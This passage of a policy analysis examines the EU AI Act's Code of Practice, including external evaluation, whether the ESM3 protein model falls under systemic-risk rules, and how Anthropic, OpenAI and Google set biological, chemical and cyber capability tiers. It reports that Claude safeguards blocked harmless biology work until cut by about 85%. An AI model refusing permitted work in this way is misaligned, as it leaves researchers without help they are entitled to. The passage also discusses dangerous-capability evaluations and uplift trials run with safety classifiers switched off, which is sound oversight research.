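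The Code also requires companies to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk (Appendix 3.5). These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey published before the Code, found that between 62 and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk. The survey measured expert opinion, not the results of audits.

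The requirement has two exceptions. A company that looks early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but it must treat their absence as extra uncertainty. A company also needs no external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and that it foresees no materially different scenarios. Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the procedure, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

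When evaluators do take part, they test what the model can do, and perhaps how well its safeguards work. Their role under Appendix 3.5 does not include judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example, an external team could correct the count from 42 tasks to 55 and show that the company had underestimated the chance of a successful attack, but the companies would still choose between company A's ceiling and company B's.

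The AI Office receives the Frameworks and Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Article 56(6) of the Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission and the AI Board to regularly monitor whether Signatories achieve the Code's objectives. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of Signatories that is supposed to keep the Code's application coherent. Because the AI Office sees every Signatory's figures, it could notice that one company accepts twenty times the risk that another does, and ask why.

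How much the AI Office can examine depends on its staff. A Model Report may contain the results of dozens of tests on several risks, and reviewing it means checking whether the company's tests brought out the model's full capabilities. In their July 2025 statement, the Chapter's drafters supported proposals to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. The amended Act requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" but doesn't specify a number of staff.

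A fixed ceiling in the Code would have removed only some of the companies' discretion. A limit of EUR 10 million a year in expected loss would have fallen within the invented company's estimate of EUR 1 to 100 million, so the decision would have depended on how the company dealt with its uncertainty. The limit would still have ruled out company A's rule, which accepts a risk of EUR 200 million a year. Without a ceiling, the AI Office has to argue that a company's justification is inadequate, which is harder than pointing to a fixed limit.

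The public can do little to check companies' risk decisions, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny. If a company accepted a 1% yearly chance of a EUR 10 billion loss, its customers might never see that figure in anything it published.

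## ESM3: a biology model at the edge of the definition

The Code's procedure applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, so it does not cover a model outside that class, however dangerous. ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, is a useful test of where the class ends.

### How ESM3 works

EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. EvolutionaryScale converted the sequence, shape and function of billions of proteins into tokens, the small units that language models process. It then hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in. Biologists enter what they know about the protein they want, such as the shape of its active part and a keyword for its function, and the model proposes the rest.

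EvolutionaryScale's announcement of ESM3 describes a laboratory test in which researchers used the model to design a new version of the protein that makes some jellyfish glow green. They gave the model the structure of a few positions at the protein's core, produced 96 of its proposals and found several that glowed, including a faint one very different from any protein in nature. Starting from that one, they tested another 96 proposals and found a protein about as bright as the natural ones. It differs from its closest natural relative at 96 of its 229 positions, which the company equates with more than 500 million years of evolution.

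ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to the developers' preprint, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train. That is about a ninth of the 10^25 threshold above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The company offers the larger versions only through an online service with safety filters, but anyone can download the smallest.

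### What it could contribute to an attack

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgements subjective, and they worked from ESM3's documentation without running experiments. They also treat getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, although these remain major obstacles.

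Researchers disagree about whether easing a few steps matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the seven steps. The chance of completing all seven is 1 in 128, or 0.8%. If a model raises the chance to 60% at four steps, the overall chance roughly doubles to 1.6%. The same help would also double the overall chance if one of the other steps were nearly impossible, but that chance would still be tiny. Qureshi and colleagues rely on reasoning of this kind. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk.

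This evidence is too weak to show that ESM3 is dangerous, but it is a reason to test the model. Article 55 would require the provider to do this testing if ESM3 counted as a model with systemic risk under the Act.

### The argument for including it

Qureshi and colleagues start with Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, because only those models can have systemic risk under the Act. They find that ESM3 plainly meets one requirement, that others can integrate the model into their products, since other software can use its output to rank, screen or design proteins. The uses of earlier ESM models support this finding. According to EvolutionaryScale, researchers have used those models to improve antibodies and to predict the clinical effects of mutations, and BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one to flag all 16 coronavirus variants of concern before the World Health Organization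 designated them.

Article 3(63) also requires that the model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 can write new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given shape, label functions and improve a design over several rounds. The Act has no rule for counting tasks. A biologist would probably count five here, while someone outside the field might count one, protein design, in five variants.

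The Act also does not define the remaining requirement, "significant generality". Recital 98 is the best support for Qureshi and colleagues on this point. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as general and able to perform a wide range of tasks. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as with the hidden protein tokens. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, so it fits the recital's wording.

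However, the wording of recital 98 would also cover a billion-parameter model trained only on weather data. A recital cannot remove a requirement that the article imposes, so recital 98 is better read as a rule of thumb for the language models that the legislature had in mind. Recital 99 supports this reading because its examples of generated content are text, audio, images and video, although it calls large generative models only "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model.

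Even if ESM3 is general-purpose, it is classified as having systemic risk only if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it has high-impact capabilities because it contributes to the four steps of an attack and is at the frontier of protein design. But they do not compare it with the most advanced *general-purpose* models, as Article 3(64) requires. ESM3 might well be better than a chatbot at designing proteins and worse at everything else, and the article does not specify whether one outstanding ability is enough.

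Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designation, helps their case more. It gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, and it refers to thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, which suggests that the drafters were willing to compare a model with others of the same modality. But Article 51 allows the Commission to designate only general-purpose AI models as having systemic risk, and Annex XIII does nothing to establish that ESM3 is general-purpose.

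### Where the wording stands against it

Despite their paper's title, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 does not currently appear to be meaningfully regulated. They blame the Act's ambiguity and, above all, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose these abilities because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission excludes models that play chess or predict the weather, even if their training used 10^24 operations.

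Qureshi and colleagues read "language" as human language, which ESM3 does not generate. They believe that ESM3 easily passes the compute half of the criterion, but they attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, when the figure belongs to the largest. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to parameters times training examples. The smallest version has a seventieth of the parameters, so it would have needed about 1.5 × 10^22 operations for the same data, which is below the threshold. This estimate is rough, since the developers may have trained the small version for longer. The difference matters because Qureshi and colleagues chose to analyse the small version, as the easiest for an attacker to copy.

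However, they do not discuss paragraph 20 of the guidelines, under which a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3's lack of human language therefore does not settle whether it is general-purpose, which depends on whether generality within one field is enough.

The Commission's own examples support arguments both for and against covering ESM3. A weather model can forecast storms, temperatures and rainfall, yet the Commission describes modelling the weather as a narrow set of tasks, and the same reasoning would exclude modelling proteins. But the Commission accepts image generators because they can produce a wide range of pictures, so a provider or a court could fairly ask why a model that can generate a wide range of proteins should be treated differently.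 One difference is that image generators serve many kinds of people, while ESM3 serves biologists. Excluding ESM3 is probably the better reading of the current text, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

### A listed risk outside the definition

The Code's inclusion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is weaker evidence of what the legislators wanted than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because independent experts wrote the Code for models that the Act already classifies. Recital 110 is better evidence, since the legislature wrote it and it mentions lower barriers to developing weapons. But it too describes risks from general-purpose AI models. A model that is not general-purpose, or not near the frontier, can therefore contribute to one of the four specified systemic risks, though its provider has no duty under Article 55.

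Obligations drop sharply at this boundary. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that a provider of a general-purpose AI model without systemic risk has no duty to report serious incidents, even if use of its model leads to deaths. The provider of a biology model that is not general-purpose has no duties at all under the Act's general-purpose chapter. EvolutionaryScale has published a framework with a voluntary commitment to evaluate risks before it releases a model.

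Qureshi and colleagues offer four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could revise the guidelines, by dropping the language criterion or adding a test for generality within a specialised field.
- The legislature could amend Article 51 so that the Commission may designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose.
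- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with civilian and military uses, which do not currently list biological models, or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term step, but it would also be the easiest to challenge in court because it depends on the disputed reading of generality. Amending Article 51 would take longer but would remove the dispute. None of these measures would retrieve copies of the small model that people have already downloaded.

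The Code would also fit a protein model badly, because its drafters clearly had large language models in mind. A Signatory must assess all four specified risks, so ESM3's provider would have to consider whether the model could manipulate voters, even though it outputs amino acids. That assessment could be quick, since the Code allows less advanced methods where they conclusively rule out a risk.

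### Too many models above the threshold

The compute presumption leaves out a frontier biology model and covers more and more language models that are no longer at the frontier. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter raised this problem in a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They assumed 5 to 15 providers because they regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant.

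They wrote that the 10^25 threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts providers and the other counts models, and a company can release many models. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, so more small developers will be able to exceed the threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model that anyone can download, is an early example of a model above the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

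The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore criteria based on capabilities, and declare that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Another critic, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, similarly told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models. A narrow scope would let the AI Office read each Model Report more closely, but it would leave older models unexamined even if millions of people use them. For that reason, Hacker and colleagues want to stop tying systemic risk to the frontier.

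### How a provider can contest the presumption

The Commission's guidelines contain a procedure for providers whose models exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced. Suppose a company plans to use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that it expects to be about as good as the best models of two years ago. It must notify the Commission at the planning stage and may attach arguments that the model will not have high-impact capabilities.

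The burden of proof is on the company, which should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data, expected tools and the length of text it can handle. The Commission will examine whether the company's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A company whose model used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has a plausible case, but it would need much stronger evidence at 10^26.

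The company cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks after its provider has mitigated them. Safeguards may be hard to separate from capabilities, though. A developer that removes virology texts from its training data has taken a safety measure, but it has also made the model less capable in virology. The Commission asks providers how they select their data, so it may treat the removal as evidence of what the model can do. Even so, a model that matched the best models in every other field would presumably still have high-impact capabilities.

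The duties still apply while a company contests the presumption. If the Commission rejects the company's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition for classification. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company, which must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The company has a right to be heard before a rejection, but the guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so a company could complete a full risk assessment before learning that it did not need one. The guidelines therefore only partly meet the chairs' request for a rapid mechanism.

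The procedure also makes little provision for reassessing models as they age. A provider presents its arguments with the notification, and the guidelines describe later reassessment, available after six months, only for models that the Commission itself has designated.

### Compute or capabilities

The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026. It can also add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but in the guidelines it noted only that it may in future use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It went a little further on the chairs' request about enforcement, describing systemic risks in the guidelines as specific to the most advanced models.

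One reason for this caution is that a developer can estimate compute before training but can only forecast benchmark scores, and a provider that wants a low score has ways to get one. Meyers and colleagues nevertheless ask the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds. They argue that compute is becoming a poor proxy for risk because of specialised smaller models and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in the rules, were among the project's supporters.

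Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude many ageing chatbots, but it would also put ESM3's largest version at about a hundredth of the threshold and still miss small models with dangerous skills. Benchmarks for each field could address both problems by excluding chatbots that have fallen behind and identifying the leading protein model. They would affect ESM3 only if the Commission accepted generality within one field as sufficient or the legislature dropped the requirement that a model be general-purpose.

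## Chemical and biological weapons: how providers set measurable tiers

General-purpose language models can now do some of the work for which EvolutionaryScale built ESM3. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can design new proteins to meet requirements such as a plain-language description of what the protein should do. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 46.0%, against 20.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, 2026). These models are clearly general-purpose, so their providers have duties that EvolutionaryScale probably doesn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code and must therefore each define tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The Code lets them decide how much help with a weapon is too much.

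### Two ways to raise the risk

Appendix 1.4 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, describes the risk as "enabling" CBRN attacks or accidents. A model can enable an attack either by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from designing a weapon and acquiring the materials to using it.

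The barriers test is about how many people could carry out an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could make a certain toxin without AI and 100,000 could make it with a model's help. The toxin is no deadlier, but there are 100 times as many potential attackers. The impact test is about how bad an attack could be. If a well-funded group that can already make known agents uses a model to develop a worse one, the number of attackers stays the same but the possible death toll rises.

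The description also covers accidents, such as a student releasing something dangerous after following a chatbot's faulty instructions, but the companies' tiers deal almost entirely with deliberate weapons development.

### The nine characteristics

A Signatory doesn't have to show that CBRN risks are systemic, because they are on the fixed list. Checking them against the Code's characteristics of systemic risk is still useful, because weapons are the kind of danger the legislature had in mind, yet they don't match those characteristics perfectly.

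The most troublesome essential characteristic is that the risk must be *specific to high-impact capabilities*. If "specific" refers to the level of risk, the most advanced models must raise the risk well above its level with less advanced ones. That is plausible for new weapons, which require abilities that only the best models come near. It is becoming less clear for known weapons. Anthropic treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that it says is not at the frontier, as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make them. If small models can give this help, the newest flagship adds less to the danger, even though the total danger is greater than before. A provider could use this to argue that help with known weapons is no longer a systemic risk, but the Code's fixed list of systemic risks rules out that argument.

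It is easy to show that an epidemic or a contaminated port would have a *significant impact on the Union market*. *Propagation at scale* is easy to show for a contagious disease, at least if spreading from person to person counts, but harder to show for chemical weapons. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, but sarin does not spread through a population like an infection. A model's ability to help with such an attack can spread, however, so chemical weapons fit Article 3(65) better than they fit the Code's paraphrase, which requires the impact itself to propagate.

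The six contributing characteristics also apply differently to different weapons:

| Contributing characteristic | Contagious engineered pathogen | Chemical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | Strongly, since designing one takes rare expertise | Less so for known agents |
| Reach-dependent | Partly: more users include more potential attackers, but one is enough | The same |
| High velocity | Spreads over weeks, probably faster than anyone can make a vaccine | Harms people within minutes |
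| Compounding or cascading | Yes, through hospitals, schools and trade | Usually limited to the site |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes, and the disease may never disappear | Deaths are permanent, but the site can recover |
| Asymmetric impact | Extreme: one release could reach millions | Large, but limited by the amount of the agent |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the Code's list of four risks but mentions only some of the Code's six characteristics. It describes the four risks as having potential for cascading effects, asymmetric impact and/or difficulty of containment. Containment is not one of the six, although it may best describe what separates a pathogen from a poison. A company should be careful about copying this text, because METR warns that the document may not fully adhere to the Code and does not necessarily represent METR's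 view of an ideal framework.

### How three companies define their tiers

Each of the three companies had a safety policy before it signed the Code. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table uses the versions that the Future of Life Institute compared in November 2025. Either company may have revised its policy since then.

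| Company and version | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce expertise needed to develop new ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat without human intervention |
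| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI divide the risk in much the same way as the Code. Their lower tiers, which concern beginners and known weapons, correspond to the barriers test, and their higher tiers, which concern experts and new weapons, correspond to the impact test. OpenAI's Critical level also includes models that need no skilled person, a danger that the Code's two tests don't cover separately.

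OpenAI also fixes a baseline, which neither the Act nor the Code does. Suppose a 2026 model helps a beginner exactly as much as a 2025 model did. The new model adds nothing compared with the 2025 model, but both may reach the High level compared with the tools of 2021. The fixed baseline prevents a company from dismissing a large increase in risk by dividing it into small steps. But it is a poor measure of how much one more model matters when people can already use several others that are equally capable.

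Google DeepMind's level is closer to an estimate of risk, since it refers to expected harm. The Code's tiers have to refer to capabilities, so the company must translate that harm into something testers can measure. Google DeepMind also has only one level. If a model reached it, the company would have to write another, because Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

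Anthropic's CB tiers do not cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI lists them as an area for research instead of giving them levels. Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks for which the Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds, but not radiological or nuclear ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, covers all four. The Code treats CBRN as one specified risk, so CB-1 and CB-2 are not enough on their own to meet Measure 4.1. There are good reasons to worry less about nuclear weapons, since a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium, but a Signatory still needs a tier for radiological and nuclear weapons, even if it is a simple one that its models are far from reaching.

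### Deaths and money

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Act and the Code give no comparable figures. OpenAI uses the definition to choose which dangers to track, not to decide whether a model reaches the High level, so it can classify a model as High without showing that the model would cause thousands of deaths.

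California's SB 53 uses much lower figures, defining catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore be a catastrophe under the Californian law but not severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Article 3(65) would cover it only if the deaths had a "significant impact" on the Union market, which would probably depend on how the public and the authorities reacted.

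The figures in OpenAI's and California's definitions describe only how severe an attack would be, and neither definition specifies how likely an attack must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. A company could adopt the figure of 50 deaths and still have no rule for deciding whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack each year is too high.

### A laboratory trial of novices

Applying the words "significantly help" in CB-1 requires a measurement, and the most direct one is a human uplift study. Such studies were rare when the Code appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one, by Anthropic, and none by the six other developers it examined. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude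 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A study like this measures the quality of a written plan, and a beginner with a good plan may still fail in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off.

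The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless kind that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They received a goal and a list of materials, some of them useless, and had to work out the methods alone. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

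The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models did help with some parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. It struggled to assemble DNA, a task for which the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone work with cells teaches more than reading about it.

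So few people finished that the main comparison had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis after the fact, and estimated that a model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely effect is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with slight harm or with more than double the success rate.

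The trial doesn't support multiplying the 1.4 by itself for each step of an attack. That would give nearly 3 after three steps, but the same analysis puts the ratio for the three central tasks at 1.32.

A company that wanted to use the trial to set a tier would have to decide on a safety margin. If it set the tier at a doubling of a beginner's success rate on a typical task, the central estimate of 1.4 would be below the tier, but the upper end of the interval, 2.6, would be above it. Measure 4.1 requires the company to allow for weaknesses in its assessment. To take this seriously, it would have to act as though the model had reached the tier, or run a larger trial.

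### What the trial can say about 2026 models

The trial gives a reasonable estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped ordinary beginners who had a stocked laboratory, and it suggests that benchmarks at the time overstated that help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as the worst case for frontier models, and there are several reasons to heed this warning.

The participants were not very good at using the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious thing to show. The Code requires testers to match the skill of a determined group of attackers, who would practise for longer. But participants who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, so practice alone may not help much.

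GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only during the trial's last weeks, and stronger models have followed. Errors in DNA sequences were a major obstacle in 2025, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems with biological training and tools already make fewer of them. This could raise the success rate in the task where the models were least useful, but it would help less with tasks that need steady hands or sterile technique. The trial cannot show how far the next generation of models will lower either kind of barrier.

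The trial also left out important parts of an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to get without attracting attention, and participants did each task separately instead of running one project from beginning to end. Most importantly, the trial tested beginners doing known tasks, so its results are relevant to CB-1 and OpenAI's High level but don't show whether a model helps experts create something new.

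### Claude Opus 5.5: from test results to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

For CB-1, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people with a basic background make known weapons. It found Opus 5.5 about as capable, so it treats the new model the same way. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. This caution is sensible given evidence like the trial's, which neither establishes a large benefit nor rules one out. The company applies the safeguards for the tier, including classifiers that check conversations in real time and block help with weapons.

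For CB-2, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 5.5 could replace scarce experts. It tested the model without the additional safeguards in its products and found that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5.1. Experts who tried to use Opus 5.5 for such work found that it struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on paper abstracts, and it made errors that non-expert users did not notice. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses prevent the model from replacing a specialist.

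Anthropic nevertheless restricts Opus 5.5 more than CB-1 requires. As with Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it blocks some dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or a weapon. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic considers much less capable than Opus 5.5 of developing new weapons, has only the ordinary CB-1 safeguards. In practice, Anthropic has an unnamed level between CB-1 and CB-2, with no published boundary.

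These restrictions hinder biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of blocks in that model by about 85% in August because too many stopped harmless work, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Organisations whose research suffers from the safeguards on Opus 5.5 can apply to a verification programme, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). This is close to what the Code recommends. Its recitals say providers should reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and Measure 5.1 lists access for vetted users as a possible safeguard.

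### The decision under Measure 4.1

Both of Anthropic's CB tiers refer to capabilities, and Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2, so the tiers meet the Code's requirements on those two points. It is much less certain whether they are *measurable*. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic uses a test of real engineering problems. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on it, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Outsiders can see this gap and watch it shrink with each release. Anthropic's published summary of the CB-2 decision lists weaknesses but gives no comparable pair of numbers.

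MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for the same decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depends on human-intensive evaluations. To the group's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests. A test that every new model passes no longer helps locate the threshold. Experts can still see whether an idea is new, but two panels may disagree, and the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible. Anthropic could better combine expert judgement with reproducibility by publishing in advance what the experts score and which result would count as reaching CB-2.

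ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes in company documents, describes a revision to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold that the company disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The old wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires that a model be able to substitute functionally for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a higher threshold, because a model can help a team a great deal without being able to replace its leading specialists.

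The difference mattered soon afterwards, in June 2026, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2. Such a model might well have crossed the older threshold. The change doesn't breach the Code, which lets companies update their Frameworks if they record how and why. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold for new weapons among the changes. Still, when a company rewords a tier as its models approach it, the AI Office has good reason to ask whether the older wording would have led to a different decision.

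Anthropic builds a safety margin into CB-1 by treating its models as having reached the tier when it isn't sure that they have. For CB-2, the extra restrictions on dual-use biology serve a similar purpose, since they take effect before the model reaches the tier. The width of that margin depends on how lasting the model's weaknesses are. A model that relies on abstracts may stop doing so once someone connects it to a library of full papers. A well-funded team with a biologist may catch errors that a beginner would miss. A lack of new ideas is probably harder to fix from outside. The Code asks companies to consider improvements after testing, so a good justification would estimate how easily an attacker could work around each weakness. Google DeepMind handles part of the problem by setting alert thresholds for its tests, which a model should trigger before it reaches the level itself.

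Independent testing is harder to judge from the outside. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators who tested the model before release. Its summary connects METR's work with AI research but does not say who the weapons experts were or whether they were independent. That matters because the Code normally requires independent evaluators for each systemic risk.

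Finally, Measure 4.1 requires a justification that the risk is acceptable. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from known weapons is "low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. The Code accepts qualitative estimates like this, but the phrase gives no probability or number of deaths, so nobody could tell from it whether the company would release a model with twice the risk. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a fuller answer in the Model Report, a separate and largely confidential document that the Code requires. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the Frameworks under the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the AI Office probably sees the same two tiers, with more of the supporting evidence.

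## Cyber offence: the restricted release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their models did not reach the companies' upper tiers for new biological weapons. That month, OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cyberattacks, and released the model two days later with its strongest cyber features held back. In April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Both decisions resemble the three steps in Measure 4.2 of the Code, which are to restrict the model, add safeguards and reassess the risk.

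### Which attacks count

Appendix 1.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, describes cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". As with weapons, the risk can come from lowering barriers for attackers or from increasing the impact of attacks. The appendix's examples include automating the search for software flaws and scaling up attacks.

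The Code does not define "large-scale" or "sophisticated", but together the two words exclude most cybercrime. Using a chatbot to send ten million clumsy scam emails is a large attack but not a sophisticated one, while using a model to read one company's email through a previously unknown flaw is sophisticated but too narrow to be large-scale. An attack on an electricity grid is harder to classify. It has one target but could cut off power to millions of people, and the Code's mention of critical systems suggests that the size of the effects can count as scale.

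"Sophisticated" describes the attack, not the attacker, so a teenager who gets a model to do the work of a professional team is covered. The word becomes harder to apply as models improve, because an attack that anyone can run with a chatbot may stop looking sophisticated. A provider could avoid this problem by comparing the attack with what a team of human professionals could do. The Code's glossary describes such a team in its definition of "non-state external threats", as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. The Code uses that definition to specify which thieves a provider must be able to stop from stealing its model, but it would also work as a measure of sophistication.

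A provider's own search for risks could still lead it to list mass fraud and other simple attacks as threats to economic security. They would then have to meet the essential characteristics of systemic risk. Scam emails probably would not, because older models also write them well.

### Speed and asymmetry

*High velocity*, one of the contributing characteristics, fits cyber offence especially well. An attack on a common program can reach its users within hours, while many organisations take weeks to install an update. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also shortest for this kind of harm. A Signatory has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with ten days for a death.

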